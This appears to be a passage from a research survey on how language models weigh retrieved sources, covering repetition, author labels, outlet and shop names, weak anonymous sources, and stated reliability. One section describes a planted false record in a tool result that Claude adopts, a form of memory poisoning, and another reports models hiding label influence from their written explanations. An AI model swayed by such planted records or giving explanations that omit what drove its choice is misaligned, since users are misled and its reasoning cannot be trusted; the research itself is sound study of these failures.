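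Repetition no longer has the uniform effect that Schuster and colleagues found. Repeating a report shifted Claude Opus 4.7 by 17 points and GPT-6 Sol by 23 points in the opposite direction, apparently away from the repeated report. A second original record had a larger effect than a repeated report on every model in the table. However, the prompts specified which record each report came from, and retrieved chunks rarely include that information.

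Instructions had a larger effect in Zhang and colleagues' study than in Schuster and colleagues'. Zhang's group restated each observer's record just before the question and told the models how to weigh evidence, including not to count repeated reports as independent. With these changes, the effect of swapping the observers' records rose from 1.0 to 64.4 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 65.0 in Qwen3.6-27B, but stayed below one point in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

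The effect of repetition also varied by model in other recent tests. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) simulated social media and found that Gemma-3-4B rated repeated statements as more truthful, while GPT-5-nano showed no significant change. Schuster and colleagues chose Gemma-3-4B to fine-tune, so it may be unusually prone to this bias.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether four models accepted false news stories when each story appeared in three copies. One model accepted 71% of the stories when the copies carried three different outlets' names, but none when they all carried the same name. Another accepted every story in both cases. When a table traced the copies to a single wire story, Gemini Pro accepted 1% of the stories, compared with 76% for three outlets without the table, but a different model still accepted 88%. More copies didn't always increase acceptance.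 Phi4, a small Microsoft model, accepted 93% of the stories when the prompt held three copies and seven unrelated reports, but only about half when it held ten identical copies.

Models may not rank sources so neatly outside the laboratory. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, attributed claims to real news outlets and found that an outlet's reliability barely affected how far 13 models, up to GPT-5, revised their own answers. Models may use reliability more easily when the prompt states it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed the same false claim more often as the stated accuracy of its source went up. Both tests set a claim against the model's own answer rather than against a second chunk, so they are only indirect evidence about the refund example.

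### Labels for human and AI authors

A label can also identify what kind of author wrote a document. Schuster and colleagues briefly compared tables attributed to "User" and "AI Assistant". All the Gemma models favored the user's table. Among the other models, smaller ones tended to favor the assistant's table and larger ones the user's.

*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) examines how such labels affect citations. The researchers gave Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 real search questions, each with a list of retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models had to answer and cite the documents they used. The researchers had Llama 3 paraphrase the documents, so each had a human-written and an AI-written version with the same content. They ran each question with no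 author labels, with true labels and with the labels swapped.

Precision here is the share of a model's citations that point to the document with the answer, and recall is how often the model cites that document. In the setup below, a human wrote the document with the answer and Llama 3 rewrote the others. Each cell gives precision, then recall, in percent.

| Model | No author labels | True labels (answer marked human, others AI) | Swapped labels (answer marked AI, others human) |
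|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 51.0 / 78.4 | 53.4 / 77.8 | 44.0 / 70.2 |
| Llama 3 | 53.5 / 71.0 | 59.9 / 77.8 | 44.8 / 69.2 |
| GPT-4 | 64.1 / 68.8 | 66.1 / 72.2 | 60.3 / 65.0 |

All three models cited the right document more reliably when it was labelled as human-written. The difference between the two labellings was about 3 to 18 percentage points across two sets of questions and several arrangements of documents, and GPT-4 was generally the least affected.

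The same thing happened when Llama 3 had rewritten the document containing the answer. The true label lowered GPT-4's precision from 63.3% to 59.7%, while falsely labelling the document as human-written raised it to 65.9%. The bias remained when Abolghasemi and colleagues used only human-written or only AI-written documents and varied just the labels, so the style of the text can't be the cause. It also remained when they replaced the word "human" with ordinary first and last names.

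The setup probably makes the labels more noticeable than they would be in practice. The researchers told the models in the prompt that some documents came from humans and others from an AI, and the document with the answer always had the opposite label from the rest. When every document had the same label, they found no consistent pattern. An operator that marks all its pages "written by AI" may see no effect, while one that marks only some of them could lose citations to those pages.

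The labels mostly changed the citations, not the answers. When Llama 3 had rewritten the document containing the answer, GPT-4 answered 73.6% of the questions correctly without labels, 74.0% with true labels and 74.2% with swapped ones. This fits van Dort and Heuss's finding that the decision to cite is partly separate from producing the answer. However, only one document contained the answer, so the models never had to choose between conflicting facts. These results suggest that if Larkfield marked its policy page as AI-drafted, the assistant might cite the page less often. They don't show whether it would also believe the forum's 60 days more readily.

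## How the named source changes which result a model picks

Schuster and colleagues tested invented sources, but real search results come from places like the BBC, Walmart or a leading medical journal, and models learn a lot about these names in training. The task is often different too, because a shopping or research assistant picks which results to show the user, and several may be acceptable.

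### The same text under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 mostly small models on pairs of news stories, research abstracts or product listings. The items in each pair had the same content but named different outlets, journals or shops. The model had to pick the better item, and the researchers calculated how often each source won against the others. If names made no difference, every source would win about half the time.

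The size of the effect varied a lot between models. For shops, the standard deviation of the winning percentages was 18 points in GPT-4.1 Mini and 20 in Phi-4, but about 6 or less in the other ten models. It was exactly zero in two very small models, probably because they always picked the same position. News outlets produced larger differences than shops in most models. Models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources similarly, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same web text.

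The preferences also depended on the subject. Models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for papers on health and medicine, and 19% for papers on computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. A sensible person would do roughly the same, though prestige sometimes outweighed subject. General science journals such as PNAS ranked high in every field.

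A model can only use a reputation if it connects the label to the source. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the label gave its name, but 53% when the label gave its handle on X, @apfactcheck, and 51% with the address of its X page. Its ordinary web address didn't cause this drop. So a label can be accurate and still lose nearly all of its effect because the model doesn't recognize it. (A false label that resembles a trusted name creates the opposite problem, impersonation.)

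Khan and colleagues also replaced the names with credentials. Models consistently favored journals with a higher h5-index, a citation measure covering the last five years. They were less consistent about the age of newspapers, and some treated an age in years differently from the equivalent founding year.

### News articles and citations

Real articles from different outlets differ in content as well as in the outlet's name. Khan and colleagues took 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. For each event, the model saw one article of each kind and was asked to choose the one that best met journalistic standards. They ran this with the outlets' names hidden, with the names shown, with an added instruction not to be swayed by the outlet, and with the names swapped between articles in three ways.

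Most of the larger models chose articles from left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they were shown the outlets' names. Models also chose an article from a right-leaning outlet more often when it was labeled with the name of a left-leaning or centrist one. The names affected the smallest models less, as in the tests with identical content.

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, looked at citations instead. They collected 1,340 questions about events in 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article, and had five models write answers citing the articles. Their measure was:

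CPI = (L − R) / (L + R) × 100%

L and R are the numbers of citations to left- and right-leaning articles, so a score of zero means an equal split. The scores ranged from 4.97% for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.64% for Qwen2.5-14B. A score of 10.64% corresponds to about 55 left-leaning citations for every 45 right-leaning ones, or 24% more. Dai and colleagues understate this difference when they say the model is 10.64% more likely to cite left-leaning news.

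Removing the outlets' names cut the scores substantially, though a slight preference for the left-leaning articles remained. Swapping the names lowered the scores further by about the same amount. The names therefore accounted for most of the preference. This fits the researchers' finding that GPT-4o could identify an outlet's political leaning from its name 99.8% of the time, but an article's leaning from its text only 63.6% of the time.

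The search step didn't cause the imbalance. When Dai and colleagues ranked the same articles with BM25 and five embedding models, the scores stayed between −2.8% and 1.6%, and changing the source names had little effect.

Both research groups describe a preference for left-leaning sources, but the AllSides labels record political leaning, not accuracy. If the left-leaning outlets in the sample also had stronger reputations for reporting, a model that chose sources only by reputation would produce a similar pattern. The experiments show that a source's name affects the model's choice, but not which of the name's associations causes the effect.

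### Measuring preference in a real search

In these experiments the researchers chose the items. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, let 12 models run their own web searches for products, hotels and research papers. Real results differ in quality and position as well as source, so the researchers needed several steps to make a fair comparison:

1. The agent receives one of 4,822 requests and writes a search query. It gets up to ten results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. It can select as many as it likes but can't open the pages.
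2. A separate model checks which of the user's requirements each result meets, without seeing its source. Its judgements agreed with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.
3. The researchers pair results from different sources that meet exactly the same requirements.
4. They show the agent the same list again in every rotation. With ten results there are ten runs, and each result appears once in every position.
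5. For each pair, they compare whether the agent selected one result when it was in a given position with whether it selected the other in that position.

Suppose a customer wants black wireless headphones for under $80, and the search finds suitable pairs at Walmart and at Larkfield Audio. Walmart wins if the agent selects its headphones when they are listed third but doesn't select Larkfield's when those are listed third. If the agent selects both or neither in that position, the result is a tie.

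Walmart might face weak competitors in one search and strong ones in another. To allow for this, Song and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate players who haven't all met the same opponents. It gives each source a rating β, with the average source at zero, and they convert the rating into a preference score:

τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2))

The number ν determines how common ties are. For example, with β = 0.4 and ν = 2, the source wins about 30% of its comparisons with an average source, loses 20% and ties the rest. Its score is the win rate minus the loss rate, 10 percentage points.

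All 12 models favored some sources and avoided others in every domain, and they mostly agreed on which. Walmart scored between +11 and +25 points in every model, while Facebook scored between −19 and −52 on hotel searches. Even similar sites could get different results, with ten models significantly favoring Booking.com and six avoiding Expedia.

These scores don't come only from the names. A Facebook post and a booking page might both mention a pool and free parking, but the booking page is more useful to somebody who wants a room, and the list of requirements wouldn't include that difference.

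### When the worse result wins

The researchers then paired results where one met all the requirements that the other did, plus one more. They counted only the cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred source and the better one from a dispreferred source, agents picked the worse one 68% of the time. With the sources the other way round, they picked it 2% of the time. Between two neutral sources the figure was 19%. (All three are medians across models and domains.)

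So if Larkfield were a dispreferred source, a model could choose headphones from Walmart that lacked one required feature over Larkfield headphones that met every requirement. Avoiding dispreferred sources seems to matter more here than favoring preferred ones. In every domain, most models chose the worse result more often when a dispreferred source competed with a neutral one than when a neutral source competed with a preferred one.

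However, the 68% overstates the effect of the names alone. The researchers had classified the sources using the same runs, so a source whose pages had some unmeasured advantage would tend to be classified as preferred and also win these comparisons.

### Hiding and swapping the source

To isolate the effect of the name, Song and colleagues replayed the saved searches in three versions. The hidden version had no web addresses, and "the website" replaced any mention of the source in the title or extract. The second version restored only the address, and the third was the original text. They tested 11 of the models, leaving out Gemini because of the cost.

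Switching from the hidden version to the original raised the average score of preferred sources by 5.8 points and lowered that of dispreferred sources by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models, the web address alone produced over 80% of this change. A template that drops the publisher's name but keeps the address would therefore preserve most of the effect. Some preference remained even with everything hidden, presumably because of the kinds of page each site offers.

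A second test swapped the addresses. The researchers took two results that met the same requirements, one from a preferred source and one from a dispreferred source, and removed the names from the text. They showed each result with its own address and with the other's, in both orders, and the model had to choose one. These are the results for five of the models. Each figure is the percentage of choices that went to the preferred address minus the percentage that went to the other:

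| Model | Shopping | Hotels | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.8 | 2.5 | 16.1 |

The table includes the largest and smallest effects for any model, 64.7 and 2.5 points. An effect of 64.7 points means that a model chooses the same product about 82% of the time under the preferred shop's address and 18% under the other's. An effect of 2.5 points means a split of about 51% to 49%. The effect was positive in all 36 combinations of model and domain, and statistically significant in all but three, all of them for hotels.

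The effects are larger than in the hidden version partly because the model had to pick exactly one result, and every choice paired a preferred source with a dispreferred one. In an ordinary search, the model could have selected both.

Song and colleagues mostly tested smaller or cheaper models. For more capable ones, the closest evidence comes from a different task. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename, for example from "Document.md" to "Document_from_Chen.md". The average effects were about 0.1 to 0.2 points for most comparisons, but these averages hide larger effects on individual documents. A filename containing "Claude" raised Sonnet's score for one document by 0.75 points and lowered its score for another by 0.56, compared with filenames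 containing the names of rival models.

### How a source becomes a shortcut

Models could learn these preferences without anyone rewarding them for favoring a brand. If one shop's products usually meet more of the requirements, a model trained to pick the better product can learn to go by the shop's name instead of checking the product.

Song and colleagues tested this with invented shops with names like Kelto and Varnis. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Each of the 5,000 training examples contained two real products for one request, and the better product met exactly one more requirement than the other. The better product carried Kelto's name half the time in one version of the training data, 80% of the time in another, and 20% of the time in a third.

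Both products in the test met the same requirements, so the shop's name gave no reason to prefer either one. The researchers also tested Amazon against eBay, Etsy and AliExpress. The table shows how often the models chose the target shop, which was either Amazon or the first shop in each of three invented pairs. The ranges cover three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

| Target shop | Before training | Had the better product 50% of the time | 80% | 20% |
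|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented shop | about 50% | about 50% | 70–75% | 25–29% |
| Amazon | 54–63% | 50–52% | 78–83% | 18–25% |

The models learned to favor or avoid a shop, even though the right answer in training always depended on the product. Training on balanced examples also removed most of the existing preference for Amazon, so developers who can train their own model may be able to reduce such preferences the same way.

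This shows that a preference can arise this way, but not that existing preferences did. There is some indirect evidence that they did. Among the 20 most common sources for each model, those whose results met more requirements on average also had higher preference scores (correlations of 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers). In *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025) found a similar shortcut in models trained only to predict an article's political bias, which tended to predict which outlet had published it.

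Exposure to a name during training explains less of a model's preference. In ten large training collections, Khan and colleagues counted how often news outlets appeared in the same documents as the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high. The researchers also found that two models built on Llama 3.1 8B had markedly different preferences after being trained further in different ways.

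Song and colleagues warn that if developers train new models on agents' past selections, the favored sources will look even better in the training data, and the preference could grow.

### Filling gaps with reputation

Search results often omit something the user asked about. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a shopper wanted a baby-blue Star Wars shirt for under $50. The results came from eBay and Walmart, and neither extract gave a price. The agent chose the Walmart result, reasoning that Walmart's typical prices made that result more likely to meet the limit.

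The researchers tested how much such guesses matter by adding the same acceptable price to both products. In separate tests, they left the price out and changed the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. One version said the web address was unrelated to the price, and another said the less preferred shop usually sold cheap products. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred source in each test.

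| Model | No price, no instruction | Same price added | "Address has no relation to price" | "The other shop is usually cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Supplying the price helped two of the models a lot and the rest only a little. Qwen3.5-27B still chose the preferred source about 94% of the time. It may have inferred other differences, such as quality or delivery, and some of the products it chose may have been better.

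The shop had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B's choices in Khan and colleagues' tests, where both listings had the same description and price. But when Song and colleagues swapped the addresses of real search results, the same model showed a 43.7-point effect. Missing details may also explain this difference, though this is only a guess because the two experiments differ in other ways.

The agent with the Star Wars shirts wrote down its assumption, but models don't always do this. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models comparing two responses favored those labeled as written by an expert, then a human, then a language model, and last those of unknown origin. The share of their written explanations that mentioned these labels was typically 0% and rarely above 2%. Reading an assistant's reasons is therefore a poor way to check whether the source affected its choice.

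### Instructions to ignore the source

The prompt about addresses and prices changed the results by at most 1.3 points, and similar instructions failed with news. Khan and colleagues told models to set aside preconceptions about outlets and judge only the article, which had little effect and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist sources. Dai and colleagues tried one prompt that asked for unbiased citations and another that had the model first analyze each article's political bias. Both made the imbalance worse in nearly all cases. The instructions may draw attention to the source's name, but neither group tested this explanation.

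Instructions about what to look for worked better. In Khan and colleagues' second case study, models chose between Amazon sellers of the same product, using 59,375 product snapshots from the United States, Germany and France. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time when asked to choose on price, up from 48.4% without guidance. It picked the fastest seller 69.3% of the time when asked to choose on delivery speed, up from 53.9%. But most of these sellers are little known, so the instructions had few reputations to override.

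Telling the model that the shop it tended to avoid was usually cheap also worked, by replacing one assumption with another. This would be a strange fix for an operator to use, because the operator has to know in advance which shop the model tends to avoid, and the new claim may be false.

Better wording might still help where a few handwritten instructions failed. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that software designed to search for better prompts found ones that lowered a measured bias toward outlet names.

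### When reputation is a good guide

A preference for certain sources can be reasonable. A medical journal's name is evidence about peer review that an abstract can't provide, and a shop's name is evidence about returns and late deliveries. Song and colleagues took their requirements from users' requests, which seldom mention such things. Some shoppers would also choose the familiar shop if two products were equally suitable.

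A shop's reputation becomes less useful as the agent learns more about the item. When a listing has no price, the shop's typical prices are a reasonable way to guess it, but they should stop mattering once the agent can see that both products cost $40. The clearest harm comes when the agent can see that one product meets an extra requirement but picks the other because of the shop that sells it. The user gets a worse product, and a small shop loses a sale it should have made.

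Authors can lose out in the same way. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with over 1,000 economics papers. The models could tell good papers from weak ones, but they rated the same paper higher when it carried the name of a top male author or an elite institution than when it was anonymous.

An operator could hide the sources, but as Dai and colleagues argue, that also removes a way to tell reputable journalism from unverified claims. Hiding them would be a mistake for Larkfield's refund question, because the labels are the only reason to choose the 30-day answer. The policy page is the right source because Larkfield sets its own refund period, not because of the page's prestige. If the search also returned a famous retailer's page offering 60 days, a model that relied on reputation might wrongly prefer it. Khan and colleagues didn't test a case like this, though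 the context dependence they found suggests that models might avoid the mistake.

For product searches, an operator could hide the source while the model checks each result against the request, as Song and colleagues did with their judging model, and reveal it only for questions such as delivery and returns. The operator would need to remove shop names from titles and descriptions as well as removing the address field. Finding those names takes some care, since "Target" and "Apple" are also ordinary words.

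## Why models accept text whose source is unknown or unreliable

In most of the experiments so far, models had at least two passages or products to choose between, but real searches sometimes find only one relevant passage. Larkfield's policy page doesn't mention headphones received as a gift, so a question about returning a gift might bring up only one forum post, which claims that gift recipients have 60 days to return them. A careful assistant would reply that Larkfield's pages don't cover gifts, and perhaps mention the post as an unconfirmed claim. In the test closest to this situation, most models repeated the weak source's claim.

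When a model repeats the only available answer from unlabelled text, that doesn't show that it treats such text as equally authoritative, because it had no other source to compare. A model might give a forum post much less weight than a policy page and still use the post when there is no policy page. When Schuster and colleagues compared sources directly, almost all the models they tested favored text from governments and newspapers over text with no label.

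### One weak source

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), a benchmark for "Synthetic Media Literacy", gave models an unreliable document. GPT-4o wrote the test's documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, in the style of seven sources. Encyclopaedia Britannica ranked highest, while 4chan, an unmoderated forum, and fanfiction.net, a site for amateur fiction, were near the bottom. The lowest category, "Unknown", was rambling, conspiratorial text with no author. Every document had a source line, so the test covers weak sources but not unlabelled chunks.

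In the simplest task, the model had to answer a question such as the size of an agency's budget. One weak document, placed among 15 irrelevant web pages, gave a figure. The researchers told the model that using the documents was optional, asked it to evaluate the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones, and allowed it to answer "I don't know". The agencies were fictional, so the model couldn't have known the answer from training, and the researchers counted only "I don't know" as correct.

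Nine of the ten models repeated the weak source at least 89% of the time, whether it was 4chan, fan fiction or "Unknown", except that Claude 3.7 repeated "Unknown" text 83% of the time. Several models repeated all three sources 99% or 100% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, repeating 4chan 37% of the time, "Unknown" text 47% and fan fiction 71%. Reasoning before answering made little difference for OpenAI's models, since o3 and o4-mini did about as badly as GPT-4o.

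The prompt may have made the problem look somewhat worse. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe it as an explicit instruction to ignore unreliable sources, but the model was actually told to discard sources that are "less trustworthy". When only one document is about the topic, there is no other to compare it with, so the instruction may not clearly apply. The model also had to write only the answer, so it couldn't add that the figure came from a fan-fiction story.

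### When a better source disagrees

Two other tasks paired the weak document with a reliable one. In one, the documents gave slightly different figures for the same fact, and the model had to answer with the reliable document's figure. In the other, each document contained a fact that the other lacked. The model wrote a summary, and a second model checked whether the weak document had influenced it. These are the error rates for "Unknown" text, alone and paired with Britannica:

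| Model | Weak source alone | Britannica gives a different figure | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 83.2% | 14.0% | 32.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |

The results for o3 are the most striking. It nearly always took Britannica's figure over the anonymous one, so something about the two documents was enough for it to tell them apart. Yet it used the anonymous text in 42% of its summaries, where Britannica didn't contradict it. (o3 did worse when the reliable document was from Wikipedia, with an error rate of 28% against "Unknown" text. Ahdritz and Kleiman don't explain this.)

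The documents also differed in writing style, so the low error rates in the middle column may not be due to the source line. To check this, the researchers took 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted conflicting details such as the color of somebody's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20% on the invented documents to 29% on the real articles, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 32% to 43%.

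Gemini's error rate rose from 9% to 24%, but it answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, so it rarely gave the unreliable article's version. When the researchers asked it to explain its answers, it usually replied that the articles conflicted and that the Reuters one was more trustworthy. Ahdritz and Kleiman reasonably count this as a failure to act on a correct judgement. For Larkfield's assistant, though, wrongly answering "I don't know" to a question about refunds would be much better than wrongly answering "60 days".

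These models date from 2024 and 2025. Tests on newer models use different tasks, so they can't show how much the numbers in the table have improved.

### A planted record

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5, in August 2026. Bronder was concerned about agents that read from a store they also write to. Larkfield's assistant might guess in one chat that gift recipients have 60 days and save the guess as a note. In a later chat, the note would come back with a record number and a timestamp, as if somebody had looked it up.

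In the experiment's deliberately artificial task, Claude had to name the color code assigned to an item (AMBER, ORCHID or SABLE) or reply ABSTAIN if it had no sufficient basis to choose. Bronder put a claim about the item's code in an earlier assistant message, put it in a tool result, or left it out. In a fourth version, the tool result had a wrapper of ten extra fields, including a status of "unchecked" and a notice that retrieval isn't verification. The planted code was wrong in 24 of the 36 conversations for each version and right in the other 12.

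| Where the claim appeared | Gave the planted code when it was wrong | Gave it when it was right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | 0 of 12 | 36 of 36 |
| Earlier assistant message | 0 of 22 | 0 of 12 | 34 of 34 |
| Tool result | 14 of 24 | 11 of 12 | 11 of 36 |
| Tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | 3 of 12 | 18 of 36 |

(Two conversations in the second row ended in unexpected tool calls, so Bronder couldn't score them.)

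The last row is weaker evidence against trust labels than it looks. The wrapper didn't reduce wrong answers, and right answers fell from 11 to 3. But Bronder kept the correct code out of the conversation, so Claude couldn't tell true records from false ones. With the wrapper, it followed 15 of 24 false records and 3 of 12 true ones, a gap that probably reflects chance. Across all 36 conversations, Claude followed the plain record 25 times and the wrapped one 18 times. The wrapper may have made it somewhat more cautious in general, though a difference of this size could also be chance.

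A label like "unchecked" can't do much better than that in this task, because if it makes a model more cautious, the model will reject correct unchecked records along with wrong ones. The plain record came with warnings too. One of its fields gave the basis of the claim as "INFERRED", and the retrieval tool's description included a note that the content it returned was not verification.

Four days later, Bronder repeated the two middle versions using only wrong codes. Claude again never adopted the claim from the assistant message, but it adopted the claim from the tool result 7 times out of 24. The difference between the two appeared again (p = 0.0047), but the rate for tool results fell from 58% to 29%. Bronder couldn't determine whether the drop was due to chance or to a change in how Anthropic was running the model. Both percentages are rough estimates in either case.

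The third study made it less likely that tool results carry special authority, a conclusion the first two might suggest. In the opening message, the user told Claude to expect two records, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text, and to inspect both. The records then appeared together in the final message, but only one was about the right item. Claude adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 conversations when the tool result contained it, and in all 60 when the ordinary text did. Claude can therefore accept a claim that doesn't arrive as a tool result, at least when the user has said it is coming.

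In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude a tool that checked the assignment against a reliable source. Claude called it in all 144 conversations and gave the correct code every time, including the 96 in which the planted code was wrong. Using the tool carried no penalty, its answers were always right, and the prompt invited Claude to use it. The run also differed from the others in several ways, so it isn't a controlled measurement of how much a checking tool helps.

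Bronder warns that a model that adopts a false code can be doing its task competently. Claude had no evidence against the record, and the task arguably asked it to read the code off that record, so its answer doesn't show gullibility. This defense is weaker for the models in Ahdritz and Kleiman's test, where the prompt asked them to evaluate the sources.

### Sources with a stated reliability

In these experiments, the model couldn't answer without the document. Other recent tests use exam questions, which a model can try to answer by itself, and add a sentence stating someone else's answer. These tests show what happens when the claim may differ from the answer the model would otherwise give.

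In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) asked four models multiple-choice questions in five languages, first without a hint and then with a sentence such as "A source that is correct 20% of the time chose option X", where X was always wrong. The table shows how often the models switched to X on questions they had answered correctly without the hint.

| Model | Source described as 20% reliable | 50% | 90% |
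|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Claude and Gemma used the stated reliability and mostly ignored a source that was usually wrong. GPT-5.4 seldom switched its answer for any of the sources. Qwen switched about a quarter of the time regardless of the stated reliability. Some of the smallest percentages may be noise, because Ravikiran and Vohra didn't report how often models switch to the same wrong option without any source. The models also had to answer without reasoning first.

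An impressive description could have a much larger effect than a number. When the sentence attributed the wrong answer to "a subject expert", the models switched 41% of the time overall, ranging from 17% for GPT-5.4 to 66% for Gemma. The prompt didn't name the expert or give any support for the claim.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, worked out how far a stated reliability ought to move a model. Suppose a source picks the right one of four options with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If the option it names is correct, the chance that it would name it is r. If a different option is correct, the chance is (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule, the source's choice should shift the log-odds of the named option (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability that it is wrong) by:

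Δ = log(3r / (1 − r))

At r = 25%, the source is no better than guessing and Δ is zero. Below 25%, Δ is negative, so the model should become less likely to choose the option the source names. A source that is never right rules out the option it names.

The researchers tested two small models with about 2 billion parameters, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, on 200 questions each. Each hint named one answer option, X. Without a hint, both models chose X 49% of the time. When a source described as 0% accurate named X, Gemma chose it 73% of the time and Qwen 79%. When the source was described as 100% accurate, Gemma chose X 78% of the time and Qwen 96%. Gemma hardly distinguished between a source that is always wrong and one that is always right. Both models moved away from X when told that a professor thought the answer was *not* X, but they apparently failed to infer that X must also be wrong when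 an always-wrong source names it.

Guo and colleagues also put the hint inside an excerpt from an external question-and-answer page, which is closer to retrieval. Some prompts warned, just before the excerpt, that it was untrusted and that the model shouldn't rely on its answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the warning cut the average shift from about 3.6 to 2.1 in Gemma and from 3.7 to 1.7 in Qwen. If a model chose an answer half the time without the hint, shifts of that size would raise this to about 97% without the warning and to between 85% and 89% with it. Both models are very small, and Ravikiran and Vohra's results suggest that some larger ones handle unreliable sources much better.

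### Four explanations

There are at least four explanations for why models accept such text, and they point to different remedies.

One explanation is that without a label, the model has nothing to rank the text by. This is true of the unlabelled refund prompt, where 30 days and 60 days look equally good. But it can't explain why models repeated 4chan and fan fiction, because every document in that test had a source line. Those models lacked a competing answer. Once Britannica supplied one, o3's error rate fell from 100% to 2%. If this is right, labelling the source of the forum post about gifts wouldn't do much to stop the assistant from repeating it.

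Another explanation is that the prompt tells the model to use the context, as the default templates in LlamaIndex and older LangChain code do. A direct order isn't necessary, since Ahdritz and Kleiman made using the documents optional. But putting a document next to a question suggests that the answer is in the document, and models seem to respond to such suggestions. In Bronder's first two studies, the user told Claude to retrieve a particular record. Claude often adopted the claim in that record but never the one in the assistant message, although the system prompt described both kinds of statement as available context. When the user announced both records in the third study, adoption rose to nearly 100%. In an extreme example from the reasoning that Guo and colleagues collected, Qwen read that a malicious actor had chosen option D to mislead, took the sentence as an instruction, and answered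 D.

Bronder changed several things between the studies, so the instruction may not be the only cause. A cleaner test would keep the passage and its source the same and change only the instruction on how to use the passage. LlamaIndex's example about Joe Biden does this, but for only one question.

Ahdritz and Kleiman say models accept text from unknown or unreliable sources because of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Most of that text comes without its web address or publisher. The model also rarely sees two documents on the same subject together, so it gets little practice at deciding which to believe. Ahdritz and Kleiman argue that models therefore have to learn about sources mostly from writing style.

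They didn't test this, and it can't mean that models know nothing about sources, since names alone changed several models' choices in Khan and colleagues' tests. It is more plausible that models learn what 4chan is like but get little practice at using a source line to decide whether to believe the text that follows. Later training must matter too, because Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the weak sources far less often than o3 did, though both presumably learned from much of the same web text.

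Guo and colleagues show one way that training after pretraining could contribute to models accepting unreliable text. They trained a tiny model on an artificial task with two sources of hints, one informative and one worthless. At first the model correctly ignored the worthless source. When they then rewarded it equally for following either source, it learned to follow both, although it still gave more weight to the informative one. Training that rewards chatbots for agreeing with users might have a similar effect, but the experiment doesn't show that it does. To test the pretraining explanation, researchers would need a separate experiment that compares otherwise identical models trained with and without source information.

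### Judging a source and acting on it

The remaining explanation is that the model recognizes a weak source but uses its claims anyway. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that all their models could identify the better sources when asked. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro summarized a Wikipedia-style article and a fan-fiction story about the same agency. In its reasoning, the model described the story as creative writing that it should use only with caution. It still included a grant program that appeared only in the story, at first indirectly and finally by name.

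Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence from the experiment in which two observers with different track records disagree. Swapping the records changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 0.67 percentage points. The effect was almost the same, 0.68 points, in cases where the model had correctly identified the better observer both times it was asked, so a failure to recognize the better source can't explain why the records had so little effect.

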